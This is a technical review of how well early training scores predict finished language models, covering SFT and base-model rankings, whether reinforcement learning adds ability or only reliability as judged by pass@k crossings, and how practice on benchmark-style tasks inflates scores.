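On BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 40.04 at SFT step 55 and the 801 model scored 31.32. Their slopes were 3.33 and 8.62, respectively. With the first scores as b, the exponent is 8.72/5.29, or about 1.65. This puts the crossing at roughly 44 times the initial amount of SFT, near step 2,450. The 801 model actually led at every shared test from step 697 onwards, and at step 3,485 it led 48.65 to 46.26. The formula predicts the right winner but puts the crossing at least 3.5 times too late, because the scores did not follow straight lines exactly. Using it also requires the slopes, which are available only after a good deal of SFT.

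On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, the 801 model started higher and learned faster, so its lead grew from 27 points to 35. Its last pretraining stage had included 15 per cent agent sessions, many of them from software projects. Some of its faster learning may come from the similarity between those sessions and the test, and a model's rate of improvement in one domain may be a poor predictor of its rate in another.

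For its remaining measure, the team tests a checkpoint of the base model under several protocols, such as likelihood scoring and prompts with or without solved examples, and keeps the highest score on each benchmark. On HumanEval, a programming test, the ranking of the protocols changed during pretraining, so using a single protocol could have hidden real progress. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and this bias grows as a developer tries more protocols, so a fair comparison needs the same protocols for every model.

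### When different base models keep their order

Early scores ranked separately developed models much more accurately. The 801 team applied Tiny-SFT to six base models and tested them on 13 standard benchmarks and five specialised ones covering long documents, factual recall and learning from information in the prompt.

| Base model | Base average | After SFT, standard | After SFT, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
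| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.67 | 83.76 | 20.54 |
| 801-30B-A3B | 73.13 | 81.34 | 28.70 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B | 73.07 | 79.88 | 10.54 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 68.49 | 78.82 | 13.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.16 | 78.27 | 11.36 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 55.73 | 63.48 | 10.72 |

After SFT, the models rank in the same order on the standard benchmarks as they did before it. On the specialised benchmarks, the correlation with the base order drops to 0.6, and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning falls from third place to last. The models and the SFT are the same in both columns, so only the choice of tests can explain the difference. Several of the standard benchmarks, including GSM8K, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, were also part of the base average, but none of the specialised ones were.

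Qin and colleagues also found that models kept their order after SFT. They fine-tuned four base models on the same 70,000 examples and tested them on the same 500 software tasks before and after. The share of tasks solved in a single attempt rose from 34.2 to 37.5 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from 21.9 to 24.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, from 7.4 to 19.6 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 7.1 to 18.7 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The researchers treat this only as a consistency check. With four models, two unrelated rankings would agree completely one time in 24.

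The gaps between the models' scores changed a great deal, although their order stayed the same. Qwen3.5-9B led Qwen3-30B-A3B by 14.5 points before SFT and by 5 afterwards. Part of the early gap probably reflected how well each base model handled the session format, which SFT teaches quickly. A developer who used the base scores to decide whether the better model was worth a higher running cost would have overestimated its advantage.

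Models of similar strength can also swap ranks without any training, when the program that connects them to the software project changes. Among the base models, MiMo-V2.5 scored 37.7 per cent with SWE-agent, ahead of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B at 34.2 per cent. With OpenHands, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B led by 39.2 to 37.5 per cent.

### From SFT to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to pick the best SFT model without running it on every candidate. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether SFT scores are good enough for this. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B on worked solutions to mathematics problems, varying the number of examples, the number of epochs and how they selected the examples. They then trained the resulting models with RLVR, with at least four runs of up to five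 days for each recipe. The project took more than a million GPU-hours. A model's score is its accuracy on a single attempt, averaged over 64 samples per problem and seven mathematics benchmarks.

To see how much of the final result the SFT score accounts for, they fitted a straight line and computed

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a model's score after reinforcement learning, ŷᵢ is the line's prediction and ȳ is the average. For Llama, R² was 0.43, so the SFT score explained 43 per cent of the variation in the final scores. Models with higher SFT scores did tend to finish higher, but there were large exceptions.

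Many of the exceptions came from repeating the SFT data. Mistral's score after SFT kept rising for up to four epochs, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two. In another comparison, eight epochs of SFT produced a better model than two before reinforcement learning, but a worse one afterwards. After SFT, a Llama model trained on varied examples without repetition was 5 per cent behind one trained on repeated data on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems. After reinforcement learning, it was 5.9 per cent ahead. With equal compute, though, two epochs on half the examples usually beat one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

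Short examples caused the same kind of error. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved faster during SFT than models trained on a random selection, but their final scores were much lower. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn but teach the model little of the reasoning that harder problems require. This is a problem for developers because many methods for selecting SFT data favour such examples.

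The reinforcement learning method helps explain these results. The researchers used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of RLVR that compares each attempt at a problem with the average of a group, here of 16. If all 16 fail, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. Suppose one SFT model solves a hard problem on 2 per cent of its attempts and another never does. Their single-answer scores on that problem differ by only 2 points, but the first model has a 28 per cent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and so of learning from the problem, while the second has none. Their pass@64 scores differ much more, at 73 per cent and 0.

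The researchers therefore tried pass@64 and the loss on held-out SFT examples as predictors. As a model begins to memorise repeated examples, its loss on unseen ones rises, even while its benchmark scores improve. The table gives the rank correlations between each prediction and the score after reinforcement learning.

| Model and what varied | SFT score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
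| Llama, amount of data and epochs | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, amount of data and epochs | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama, selection of examples | 0.69 | n/a | 0.94 |
| Mistral, selection of examples | 0.70 | n/a | 0.98 |

Held-out loss works as a predictor only when all the models have trained on data from the same source. Otherwise, the loss also depends on how closely each model's training data resemble the held-out examples. Pass@64 works even when the sources differ, but it takes a lot of compute, because the researchers drew 256 answers per problem to estimate it.

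These correlations look very strong, but each comes from only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. Each final score is also the best from several runs and checkpoints, which favours recipes whose results vary more. Predicting the models' final scores was harder than predicting their order. For Mistral with varying amounts of data, pass@64 gave an R² of 0.57, with an uncertainty of 0.32.

The table does not include the Qwen3 results. SFT greatly raised Qwen3's scores, but the final scores were mostly about the same as or lower than those of the model that had skipped SFT. Kang and colleagues present these results only as examples. For some model families, SFT scores may predict final scores even less well than they do in the table.

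### Where pretraining loss predicts the final result

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a case in which prediction works across the whole pipeline. They used chess, because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. Their models, of 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned first from records of human games. SFT then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for solving puzzles without a single wrong move. The researchers ran reinforcement learning from many pretraining checkpoints at four model sizes and fitted

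R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀).

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C₀ is a fixed reference value of C, so f(L) is the predicted R when C equals C₀. The slope g is the gain in R from a tenfold increase in C.

Models with lower pretraining loss tended to score higher after reinforcement learning, and the absolute rank correlation rose from 0.93 at the smallest amount of compute to 0.99 at the largest. Pretraining loss predicted scores after extensive reinforcement learning better than it predicted scores just before reinforcement learning began. The slope also increased with the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84). Models with more pretraining therefore tended to start higher and improve faster, so their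 lead usually grew.

In a smaller experiment in mathematics, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, 70 per cent of them from mathematical text, then trained 14 checkpoints with SFT and reinforcement learning. The checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again improved faster and reached higher final scores.

These results are consistent with the evidence for catastrophic overtraining. The mathematics model saw at most 200 tokens per parameter, far below the 2,500 or so at which OLMo-1B began to decline. Each checkpoint also had its own short learning-rate decay, so the rate had fallen equally far at all of them. The loss was an unusually relevant measure because most of the pretraining text concerned the subject of the final test. With a general web corpus, a model can lower its average loss by learning text that has little to do with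 mathematics.

On easy puzzles, the strongest models came close to the maximum score and their fitted slopes flattened, so the researchers describe the relationship as a local trend. The relationship also concerns single-attempt scores. Reinforcement learning had much less effect on pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, which is relevant to the debate over what reinforcement learning adds to a model.

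### Open-ended answers and abilities that appear late

The usual base-model tests can be a poor guide to how the finished model will perform on open-ended tasks, which, unlike mathematics and chess, lack answers that a program can check. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found that base models' scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with their finished versions' scores on HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions against lists of criteria. A model that can pick the correct medical fact from a list may still leave it out of a written reply, or give a reply that is incomplete or not suitably cautious.

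Researchers have proposed a test that a base model can take without writing a reply. The model is given two answers of similar length, one that meets every criterion and one written to violate some of them, and is scored on how often it picks the better answer. The researchers built 28,683 such pairs from HealthBench and three other benchmarks, which cover law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing. They tested 16 base models ranging from 4 billion to a trillion parameters, and the results correlated above 0.9 with the scores of the finished models.

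That figure should be read with caution because the finished models had gone through their own developers' post-training, so the experiment did not hold post-training constant. The models also varied so much in size that any test larger models pass more often would have predicted their results fairly well. The pairs came from the same benchmarks that Li and colleagues wanted to predict. Some small models chose correctly only about 40 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, so the test probably also measures whether a model can handle long prompts and the answer format. In a more controlled check, three models went through the same reinforcement learning on HealthBench. Qwen3-4B overtook the larger Qwen2.5-7B, as the test had predicted, and Qwen2.5-14B finished first.

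Sometimes the benefit of pretraining data does not show up in the base model. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) cites experiments by Akter and colleagues (2025) in which high-quality pretraining data produced abilities that appeared only after post-training. Larger supervised fine-tuning datasets removed some of the benefit.

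Their own contribution is a mathematical model, a very simple transformer that has to infer a linear rule from examples in its prompt. Its trainable part is a matrix V, and after SFT

V = V_SFT P + V_pre (I − P),

where P projects onto the directions of the input space that the SFT data cover. In those directions, the SFT data alone determine what the model does. In all the others, it keeps what it learned in pretraining. If two pretrained models differ only in directions that SFT covers, their difference fades completely, and if they differ elsewhere, it persists. This also suggests why more SFT data can erase an advantage from pretraining, since broader data leave fewer directions untouched. In a real language model, SFT rarely overwrites anything so cleanly, so the formula is best taken as an illustration.

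The value of a checkpoint also depends on the post-training recipe. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports experiments that applied reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, with and without SFT first. From every checkpoint, reinforcement learning alone gave worse results on harder mathematics problems than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Adding mathematical text to the pretraining data narrowed the gap substantially. A developer who planned to skip SFT would therefore have more reason to include such text than one who planned to use it.

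### Why some rankings hold and others break

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how far apart the models were initially. Suppose model A leads model B by m points at the early stage, and the difference between their later gains is normally distributed across pairs, with mean zero and standard deviation s. A then stays ahead with probability Φ(m/s), where Φ is the standard cumulative normal distribution. If s is 2 points, a model with a 1-point lead stays ahead 69 per cent of the time, and one with a 6-point lead does so 99.9 per cent of the time. Before SFT, the scores of the 10 later checkpoints of the 801 run spanned 1.2 points, while those of the six base models spanned 21, so the ranking of the base models was probably more stable.

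A high correlation across very different models therefore gives little assurance about the decisions developers usually face, such as choosing between two data mixtures or two late checkpoints whose scores differ by a point. In these cases, a short SFT on each candidate, preferably with repeated seeds, is the safer test.

Kang and colleagues' better predictors ranked the same models more accurately than the SFT score did, so spread cannot be the whole explanation. An early score also predicts better when it measures what the next stage will use. Pass@64 measures this for reinforcement learning because it counts the problems that the model sometimes solves. Pretraining loss measured it in the chess experiment because predicting good moves was already most of the task.

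How well an early score predicts the finished model also depends on what raised the score. More pretraining data improved Shen and colleagues' models generally, and the benefit lasted. Repeating SFT examples or choosing short ones raised the score after SFT but helped less later on. Developers who select for a score will tend to find changes like these, even unintentionally. *No Second Run* describes another, mixing SFT data into pretraining too early, which can raise base scores but leave less room for later improvement. A correlation measured before anyone was trying to raise the early score may therefore weaken once a team starts targeting it.

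## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only reliability

A model trained with RLVR usually beats the model it started from when each gets one attempt at a problem, but often loses to it when each gets hundreds. This compares two stages of one model, whereas the reversals discussed so far compared two training choices, but the winner again depends on how researchers measure. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning (RL) teaches a model anything new. Below, "starting model" means the model just before RL, whether a base model or one already trained with SFT.

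### How a starting model can overtake its RL-trained version

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves each with probability 0.05 per attempt. After RL, the model solves the first with probability 0.9 and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, pass@k is 1 − 0.95^k for the base model and (1 − 0.1^k)/2 for the RL model.

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | RL model |
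|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 13 | 0.487 | 0.500 |
| 14 | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| 256 | above 0.999 | 0.500 |

The RL model is nine times as likely as the base model to be right on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when both get 14 attempts per problem and solves almost every problem within 256.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a theory of how RL could cause such a loss. The theory assumes that a model chooses from a fixed set of solution strategies that it uses across many problems. RL multiplies the probability of choosing strategy j by exp(τf_j), where f_j is the strategy's average success rate and τ grows with training. The probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, so raising the probability of one strategy lowers that of others.

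For example, suppose one strategy always solves problems A and B but never C, another solves only C, and the model initially uses each half the time. Its average pass@1 is 0.50. If RL raises the first strategy's probability to 0.9, pass@1 rises to 0.63, but the success rate on C falls from 0.5 to 0.1. With five attempts per problem, the starting model scores 0.97 and the RL model scores 0.80.

Liu proves that if each strategy can solve some problem that no other strategy can, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. After such an update, the starting model is certain to overtake the trained model on pass@k at some k if only strategies with below-average success rates can solve the starting model's hardest problems. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, RL can shift towards it without lowering the success rate on any problem.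 Liu assumes a fixed set of strategies, so the proof doesn't show whether RL ever creates a new one.

### Evidence that RL narrows what a model can solve

Much of the debate goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025), which compared RL models with their starting models at large k, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, among others, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a hard school competition. Other tests covered programming and questions about images. Both versions of each model received the same prompt, without solved examples.

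The RL models led at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

The researchers also ran RL themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and keeping 821 similar ones for testing. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

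| Training step | Pass@1, training set | Pass@256, training set | Pass@1, test set | Pass@256, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while pass@256 fell by 2 points. On the test set, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points over the same steps, and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Later training therefore mostly helped with the problems used in training. On at least one test, MATH-500, pass@256 was a point above the base model's at step 150 and fell below it only later.

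A model given many attempts can guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, one RL model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and its base model solved those 19 and four more. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

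Yue et al. (2025) concluded that current methods of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) help a model find correct solutions more often but do not give it reasoning abilities beyond those of the base model. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by distillation, which uses a stronger model's worked solutions, stayed well above its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. This was presumably because it had learned from solutions it would not have produced itself.

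This conclusion depends on what counts as an ability. The researchers acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random text would contain a correct solution. Calling a problem "solvable" at k = 256 effectively sets a minimum success rate of very roughly one in several hundred. A model whose success rate rises from one in a million to one in two has gained something by any practical standard.

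### Tasks where RL widened what a model could solve

Mathematics and programming are common in pretraining data, so a base model may already know most of what RL could teach it in those subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, also tested other subjects. They built Guru, a set of 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, program simulation and tables, and used it to train Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

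On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter curves crossed at k = 64, much as in the earlier work, but the 32-billion-parameter RL model stayed ahead at every k tested. On Zebra Puzzles, logic grids solved by combining clues about who lives where, RL raised pass@k at both sizes, even at large k. The researchers think such puzzles are rarer in pretraining data. In separate training runs, mathematics, code and science scores improved even when RL used problems from other subjects, whereas logic, simulation and table tasks improved mainly with training on the same subject. This suggests RL brought out existing skills in the first group and taught new ones in the second.

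This evidence is indirect, because nobody measured how often Zebra Puzzles appear in Qwen's pretraining data. Some of the gain could also come from learning to write long, structured answers in the required format. Cheng and colleagues also found that raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied, improved the RL models' pass@k at large k. In the earlier experiments, a higher temperature helped slightly but did not close the gap.

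Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes problems that a model must solve within 256 tokens, too few for the ordinary step-by-step method on the harder ones. The pretrained model never succeeded on the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts. RL kept raising the success rate on the hardest problems after a simpler training method had stopped helping. A model can solve these problems only by taking shortcuts, which may be valid compressed methods or invalid steps that happen to reach the rewarded answer, so the researchers also had to inspect the solutions.

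The result also depends on the reward. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to produce a target output that it initially produced about 0.5 per cent of the time. Rewarding only complete success failed, unsurprisingly, since only 8 per cent of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. Rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50 per cent. However, a success rate of 0.5 per cent already gives a pass@256 of 72 per cent, so the experiment shows that RL can make a rare behaviour common, but not that it can add one the model could not already produce.

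Shen and colleagues found that on easy chess puzzles, RL mainly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it made correct moves that had been nearly absent more likely, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

### Truncated answers and crossings due to chance

Evaluations limit how many tokens a model may write, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong. If one model writes longer answers than the other, this truncation can change which scores higher. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Chen Yang, 2026) examined this problem and whether published crossings could be due to chance.

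A crossing is a claim about two values of k at once, that the RL model is better at a small one and worse at a larger one. Separate error bars at each k cannot establish it. They are also hard to combine, because researchers estimate pass@k for every k from the same answers. If c of n answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Chen Yang's test subtracts the starting model's estimate from the RL model's on each problem and averages the differences to get a curve, D(k). Comparing the models on the same problems in this way makes the test paired. It then puts a band around the whole curve,

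D(k) ± c\*σ(k),

where σ(k) is the standard error across problems. To choose c\*, a computer repeatedly gives each problem a random weight, the same at every k, and measures how far the curve moves by chance. The band should contain the entire true curve 95 per cent of the time. A crossing counts as supported only if the band lies wholly above zero at some k and wholly below zero at a larger one.

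Of nine public RL models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model met the standard. It passed narrowly, and failed after a correction for testing several models. It was one of four models in the group that had also been among Yue and colleagues' main examples, all of which showed a visible crossing. A failed test is weak evidence that no crossing exists, since a test with 1,000 problems often misses small losses. For one of the nine models, Chen Yang estimated that detecting the loss reliably would take about 8,000 problems.

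The effect of truncation is clearest for DeepScaleR, an RL model with 1.5 billion parameters, tested on the same 1,000 problems under three limits.

| Token limit | Answers cut off, starting model | Answers cut off, RL model | RL model's lead at k = 1 | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | visible, unsupported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | supported |

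More than half of the RL model's lead at 8,000 tokens disappeared when both models had enough tokens to finish their answers. The 8,000-token limit had also hidden a real crossing by lowering the starting model's scores. Truncation can put RL models at a disadvantage too. On programming problems with a 2,000-token limit, two RL models had more answers cut off than their starting model and scored below it at every k up to 64. At 8,000 tokens, both beat it at k = 1 and neither showed a supported loss.

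The cleanest comparison used 1,060 competition problems not in DeepScaleR's training data, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 128 answers per problem. DeepScaleR led its starting model by 7.6 points at k = 1 but trailed it by 2.0 at k = 128. ProRL, a model trained with RL for unusually long, went from 11.4 points ahead to 2.1 behind. The data supported both crossings, but did not support a loss for either of two 7-billion-parameter models. Crossings therefore occur, but they are smaller and less general than they appeared in the early graphs.

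The losses came from a small group of problems. DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed every attempt at 33 of the 1,060 problems that their starting model had solved at least once. RL helped on most of the others, including most hard ones. For example, the starting model solved each of two AIME problems on 14 of 128 attempts, whereas ProRL solved one on 105 attempts and the other on none. The RL models almost always finished their answers to the lost problems, and more than half of those answers gave the same wrong result. RL had apparently strengthened a mistake along with the correct methods.

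In a controlled experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3,000 new problems, Chen Yang extended the comparison to 4,096 attempts. Four versions trained with RL fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts, although the uncertainty band supported this crossing for only one. All four finished 10 to 17 problems behind, while a version trained by SFT on written solutions finished 24 ahead. This fits the earlier distillation result, but the RL runs lasted only 100 updates.

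### What changes when RL raises pass@1

Shan Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, divides the gain in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" means reaching an answer within the token limit, "reliability" means being right once finished, and "reach" means solving problems that the starting model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the equivalent losses. Leaving reach aside,

pass@1 = share of answers finished × share of finished answers that are correct.

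Suppose RL raises the share of responses that finish from 60 to 90 per cent, and the share of finished responses that are correct from 80 to 82 per cent. Pass@1 then rises from 48 to 73.8 per cent. Of this 25.8-point gain, 24.6 points come from finishing more often (30 points × 0.82) and only 1.2 from greater reliability (0.60 × 2 points).

Across 20 released RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, 82 per cent of the change at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens came from finishing answers within the limit. When the models had enough room to finish, the gain was mostly in reliability. Solving problems beyond the starting model's reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Shan Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and five held up as real gains after more sampling and closer reading. The starting models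 had already learned to write long reasoning, many of them by distillation, so RL may have added less than it would to ordinary base models.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the individual token choices that account for RL's improvement in accuracy. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4 per cent of positions. This hybrid scored 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain.

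Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model usually did, raised pass@1 to 13.2 per cent, which was 35 per cent of the gain from RL. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the way the RL model checks its work, cut the score to 4.5 per cent, so the benefit of a reflective word depends on where it comes. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the changes were ordinary content words rather than reflective ones.

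With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, the RL model 61.4 and the base model 61.6. Only the hybrid's lead over the RL model was statistically significant. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore does not require the RL model's full loss of variety. Changing a small number of tokens can still change the reasoning a lot, because each one affects everything that follows. The hybrid's answers, for example, were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results do not show whether RL created any reasoning that the base model could not have produced.

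### What pass@1 and pass@k can show

Pass@1 is the relevant measure for someone who asks once and uses the answer, and higher reliability is a real improvement for them even if the model has learned nothing new. The test should use the user's token limit, since an unfinished answer is no use to them. A researcher who wants to know whether RL improved reasoning needs a limit high enough for both the base model and the RL model to finish. Even then, a higher pass@1 does not show that the RL model can solve more problems.

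A person seeking harmful help can try many times. For assessing this risk, pass@k is the better measure if the person can tell which attempt succeeded, for example by running attack code. Otherwise, pass@k overstates the danger, because a single success among hundreds of failures may be of little use to them.

Assessors also need to sample at the number of attempts, k, that concerns them. A model that solves a task once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77 per cent chance of failing all of 256 attempts, but a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 4,096. After 256 failures in a row, assessors can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate is below about 1.2 per cent.

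Reliability matters for risk even when pass@k is high, because long tasks require many successes in a row. If a task has 20 steps, and nobody can check or repeat them individually, raising the success rate of each step from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of finishing from about one in a million to 12 per cent, which is in practice a gain in ability.

Average scores can also hide which tasks a model gained or lost in RL training. On the 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts at each, DeepScaleR failed 33 that its starting model solved and solved about 12 that the starting model failed, which left it 2 points behind. If those had been dangerous tasks, an assessor who tested only one of the models would have missed the ones that only the other could solve.

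## Test familiarity and leaked test questions

A model can score well on a benchmark because it was trained on that type of question or on the test questions themselves. Either advantage can be large at one stage of training and absent at another.

### Practice with the type of task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean giving a model practice at the kind of task a benchmark tests. Developers do this when they add instructions with answers to the pretraining data, as with Qwen 1.5, or choose a data mixture by its benchmark scores, as with Llama 3. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test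 task acceptable, unlike training on the test questions. But developers do it to different extents and rarely publish their training data, which makes their models hard to compare.

To measure the effect, they tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU, which asks knowledge questions with four lettered options, and on GSM8K. They then fitted

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε.

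A is a model's accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing, ε is noise, and C is pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens. Accuracy stays at the level of random guessing until log C reaches c, then rises with slope α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. The researchers chose that date because technical reports began mentioning such practices in late 2023.

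The newer models scored 7.3 points higher than the older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models gained much more, and the remaining difference on both tests was about half a point and not statistically significant. The MMLU result held even when the researchers picked the best of five learning rates for the newer models only.

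Training on practice data can also create a gap of this size. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models on the practice data, and the fine-tuned versions beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned both versions further, each lead fell to 0.6 points.

Changing the question format had a similar effect without any training. Researchers usually score ARC and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by the likelihood a model assigns to each answer's full text. Scored this way, the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the same answers as lettered options, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Scoring MMLU by the text of the answers instead of the letter removed the newer models' lead. Much of their apparent advantage in knowledge was therefore skill at picking a letter. Leaked questions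 are a less likely explanation, because a model that had memorised the answers should do well in either format.

### Claims about progress and sudden emergence

These results mean that less of the rise in benchmark scores can be credited to better use of compute. The researchers plotted the best score achieved at each amount of compute, once for older models and once for all models. Equal fine-tuning shrank the area between the two curves to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. It also changed models' MMLU ranks by 4.8 places on average and by up to 16. Before fine-tuning, every model in the Pythia family scored at the level of guessing, while Qwen 1.5 looked clearly superior. Afterwards, the two families followed much the same trend.

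Newer models can still be better in practice. Llama 3 8B roughly matches Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of compute to pretrain, but it has a ninth of the parameters, so it is far cheaper to run.

The same experiments bear on emergence, the claim that some abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly above a certain scale. For the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining. After the models trained on 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰, or 23 times less compute. A straight line in the logarithm of compute also fitted the scores much better, with R² rising from 0.63 to 0.95. On GSM8K, training on 320,000 examples lowered this threshold about 17-fold.

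The jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score instead of accuracy, the metric some researchers had blamed for such jumps. Accuracy gives no credit for a nearly right answer, whereas the Brier score measures the error in a model's probabilities and so can register gradual improvement. On these two tests, then, the threshold partly marks the scale at which a model can handle the task without practice, and smaller models had more of the tested ability than their scores reflected.

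### Whether equal fine-tuning hides a real difference

The newer models' lead is a fading effect, in the terms used for training choices. Whether the early lead was misleading depends on what the test is meant to measure. MMLU is meant to measure knowledge, not skill with lettered options. The lead disappeared under another format without further training, which is good evidence that this skill confounded the comparison.

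The case is weaker for GSM8K. The practice data contained 200 million tokens of mathematics, enough to teach a model some mathematics as well as the form of the task. If the newer models had learned to reason better during pretraining, the older ones may have caught up by learning the same thing later. The newer models' lead would then have been real, and anyone using them without fine-tuning would have benefited from it.

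The adjustment also assumes that models get enough practice for their earlier practice to stop making a difference. On two harder tests, the lead shrank but remained significant, falling from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest level of MATH. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice data did not match the test, since most practice questions had four options and MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 after fine-tuning and was no longer significant. This supports their explanation, although some real advantage may remain.

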